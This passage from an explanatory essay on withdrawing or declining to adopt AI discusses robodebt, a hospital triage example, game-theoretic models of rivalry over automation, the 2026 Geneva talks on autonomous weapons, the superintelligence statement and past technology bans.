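People harmed by a system can rarely switch it off themselves. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) defines abandonment as a decision "from above", usually in response to calls "from below". Australia's "robodebt" system wrongly accused thousands of people of receiving too much in benefits and required them to prove that they owed nothing. It ran for nearly four years despite critical reviews, press coverage and legal challenges. The cases closest to collective self-determination are nine in which city councils banned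 facial recognition or predictive policing after years of campaigning.

The German state of Baden-Württemberg withdrew much more easily. While still testing PRECOBS, a program that predicts where crimes will happen, it invited an independent review, which informed its decision not to adopt the program.

Redden and colleagues gathered their cases in 2020. Few governments published a register of the systems they used, so the share that the 61 cancellations represent is unknown. In the more recent *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched 2,109 entries in a public database of AI incidents and found 91 AI systems that organisations had abandoned between 2016 and 2025, 77 of them after release. Ethical concerns contributed in 81 cases.

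Chappidi and Singh also surveyed 28 people who work on AI, a small, self-selected sample. The respondents described 12 abandoned projects, many of which had ended before release for practical reasons such as poor data or cost. They also described five that went ahead, including one to detect disease outbreaks, although they thought their organisation should have stopped them. Most reported no formal process for deciding whether to stop a project. The hospital could easily avoid this problem by naming, before it installs the ranking system, the person who may stop it and the evidence that would be enough to do so.

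Two recent cases from outside these studies show different reasons for withdrawing AI. Amsterdam spent years developing a program to flag welfare applications for investigation, and tried to remove its biases. The city chose to drop the program after a 2023 test on real applications revealed new biases. In 2024, the Los Angeles school district had little choice but to switch off a chatbot called Ed about three months after launching it, because the company that built it had run into financial trouble and sent most of its staff home.

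### Keeping the way out open

The hospital can prepare for withdrawal before it signs anything:

| What makes leaving hard | How it would happen at the hospital | What keeps leaving possible |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skills | Newer nurses have never ranked a full waiting room themselves | Regular shifts without the software |
| Contracts | The hospital owes a large fee if it leaves within five years | A trial, then permission that expires unless the council renews it |
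| Data formats | Only the company's software can read the triage records | Regular exports in a standard format, which another program can open |
| Lost staff | The hospital cut nursing posts when it installed the system | No cuts until the trial is over |

Keeping a manual service going need not take much time. If the hospital switches the software off for one of the week's 21 eight-hour shifts, and four or five nurses take turns at the triage desk, each ranks patients by hand about once a month. It is uncertain whether that is enough practice. The Polish doctors found fewer growths without AI after it was introduced than they had before, which is a reason to measure the nurses' performance on those shifts rather than assume it has held up.

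An ethical objection to such shifts is that, if the software really does catch more heart attacks, patients who arrive while it is off face a greater risk so that the district can still choose whether to use it. The hospital could reduce that risk by having the nurse rank everyone first and the software check her list a minute later. She would still get practice, and the software could still flag a heart attack she had missed.

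An expiry date also protects the district only if its clinics can still work without the AI. If the nurses have lost their skills and the old forms are gone, the council will renew the contract regardless of the evidence.

### When the neighbouring hospital automates

A community that keeps its own way out open can still come under pressure from others. Suppose two hospitals compete for patients and funding. Each can require human approval before a patient gets a bed, or let software assign beds by itself. The table gives each hospital's payoff, with the first hospital's number first, and higher numbers are better:

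| | Second hospital keeps approval | Second hospital automates |
|---|---|---|
| **First hospital keeps approval** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First hospital automates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A hospital that automates alone gets a payoff of 4, because it treats patients faster and takes funding from its rival, which gets 1. If both automate, neither gains an advantage over the other, and both lose a safeguard.

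If the second hospital keeps approval, the first gets 3 by keeping it too and 4 by automating. If the second automates, the first gets 1 by keeping approval and 2 by automating. So the first hospital does better by automating, whatever its rival does, and the same reasoning applies to the rival. The result is what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma: both hospitals automate and get 2, although each would get 3 if both kept approval.

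A promise doesn't help, since each hospital gains by breaking it, but an enforced penalty does. If the health ministry takes 2 points from any hospital that automates, automating while the rival keeps approval is worth 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 from keeping approval too. Automating when the rival also automates is worth 2 − 2 = 0, less than the 1 from holding out. Each hospital now does better by keeping approval, whatever the other does.

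The ministry also has to catch offenders. If it catches half of the violations, a penalty of 2 averages 1 per violation, which only cancels the gain from automating. Inspectors therefore have to catch more than half, or the ministry has to set a larger penalty.

Now suppose that automating alone is worth only 2.5, perhaps because patients distrust the hospital or its insurer charges more. If the rival keeps approval, a hospital gets 3 by doing the same and 2.5 by automating, so it has no reason to cheat. If it expected the rival to automate, it would still automate too, because it would get 2 rather than 1. The hospitals therefore need assurance that both are keeping approval, but they don't need a penalty for automating. They might provide that assurance by publishing their bed-assignment logs, for example.

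The assurance has to be fairly strong. If *p* is the probability that the rival keeps approval, keeping it is the better choice when

3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

which is true when *p* is greater than two-thirds. A hospital that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to keep approval will automate, even though both would be better off if neither did.

These numbers are based on the assumption that the hospitals do worse if both automate than if neither does. If software assigned beds safely and saved money, both might get 3.5 by using it, and an agreement to keep human approval would protect staff but leave patients worse off. The payoffs are also the hospitals' own, so the district would have to check that they match what is good for patients. Many other decisions about AI involve little rivalry. An Amish district loses almost nothing when the next town buys smartphones, so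 it can hold out alone far more easily than a business with competitors.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Rivalry over AI is most dangerous between armies. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. A country that requires a person to approve each strike may fear losing to one that doesn't, particularly if the enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator. A country that loses a war may not get another chance to respond, whereas a hospital can respond to a rival's choice the following year.

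In November 2026, states discussed rules for these weapons in Geneva at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. If each party were 99 per cent likely to accept a proposal, independently of the others, the chance that all 128 would accept it would be about 28 per cent (0.99¹²⁸).

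Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the campaign for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that 98 states supported negotiating one or were open to it. The count comes from a campaign group, and Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* is worded more strongly. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

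The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss chair called this a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. Campaigners called it a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

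Supporters of a treaty argue that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned before the conference that failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed. Another argument draws on Collingridge's dilemma. Activists say armies have in a few cases already used drones that strike independently, but the weapons aren't yet widespread, so states can still restrict them before every army depends on them.

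Russia replied that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons, and that talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms. A treaty would also be hard to enforce, because a drone that waits for approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. If inspectors missed most violations, a binding treaty might restrain only the countries that chose to comply.

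The two-hospital example also bears on the choice between binding and voluntary rules for autonomous weapons. If an army gains a real advantage by automating alone, it has no reason to hold back under voluntary norms. If the weapons are unreliable enough to hit their own side or start a war by accident, the advantage may be small, and voluntary norms could work as long as each army could see that the others were following them. The American position therefore makes most sense if autonomy is less useful in war than its enthusiasts believe. The ban supported by the 98 states makes most sense if somebody can detect violations, and many of those states give up little by supporting it because they were unlikely to lead in building the weapons.

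States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere without the consensus rule, as some observers and former military officers suggest. States did this for anti-personnel landmines in 1997. Most countries joined that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they would leave it because of the threat from Russia. A ban without the main military powers can therefore last for decades and change what most armies do, but it is weakest among members that border a country outside it.

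### Two conditions for superintelligence

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, applies the same idea of holding back to AI development. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people have signed it.

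The two conditions match the difference between controlling a technology and authorising it. The public could decide that it didn't want a superintelligence even if scientists agreed that it would be safe. If voters in one country wanted one before scientists thought it safe, they would have to wait under the statement. This limit on their self-determination is defensible, because a superintelligence that escaped control would harm people who had no vote. Similarly, in the case of the Peruvian factories, a majority's approval didn't entitle it to pollute Bolivia.

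The statement is only a few lines long and doesn't specify who would judge whether its conditions are met. "Public" could mean the citizens of the country where the developer works or everyone on Earth, which is the boundary problem on a global scale. If "broad consensus" meant near-unanimity, a few sceptical scientists could block development for just as long as one state can block a weapons treaty. That delay would burden people who hope a superintelligence would cure their disease, though the prohibition wouldn't cover narrower medical AI.

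Enforcing an agreement not to build superintelligence depends partly on whether developers expect to control it. A developer that expects to lose control has no reason to build it first, so it may need only assurance that others will stop too. But if it expects to keep control, it may see an enormous advantage in being the only one to build it, and then only a penalty would stop it. Disagreement about the danger of superintelligence therefore affects what kind of agreement could prevent it, as well as whether anyone should try.

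### Is adoption inevitable?

History doesn't support the general rule that somebody will always build and use a powerful technology, though many people would cite it to dismiss such proposals as pointless. In 1995, the convention that governs the Geneva talks banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army relied on them. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine are believed to have them now.

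States have also restrained a profitable, widely used technology. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The treaty restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed outside it, which worked like the ministry's penalty on the hospitals. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. It helped that companies could develop substitutes.

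Austria has held out against nuclear power even though several of its neighbours use it. In November 1978, after a nuclear power station had been built at Zwentendorf, 50.5 per cent of voters rejected starting it up. The plant has never produced nuclear power, and Austria still has no working nuclear power station, but it imports some electricity from neighbours that do. Austria's experience is good evidence that a community can refuse to host a technology even after paying for it, and can sometimes still use what that technology produces elsewhere.

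Other cases are less encouraging. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to develop them. Blinding lasers may have been easy to give up because armies had other ways to disable soldiers. AI has far more uses than any of these technologies, and anyone can copy an open-weight model in minutes. A worldwide ban on using AI to rank patients would probably fail. A ban on training the most advanced models is more likely to work, because training them currently requires large data centres and chips that come mostly from one company, and inspectors could look for these.

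Many hospitals will therefore probably use AI to rank patients, but that doesn't mean this hospital must, or that it must do so this year. Believing that automation is inevitable can also help make it happen. In the version of the two-hospital example where assurance is enough, each hospital keeps human approval only while it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. A salesperson who persuades both boards that everyone is about to automate could cause them to automate, even if neither had planned to. The district's board should ask the other hospital what it plans to do before accepting that argument.
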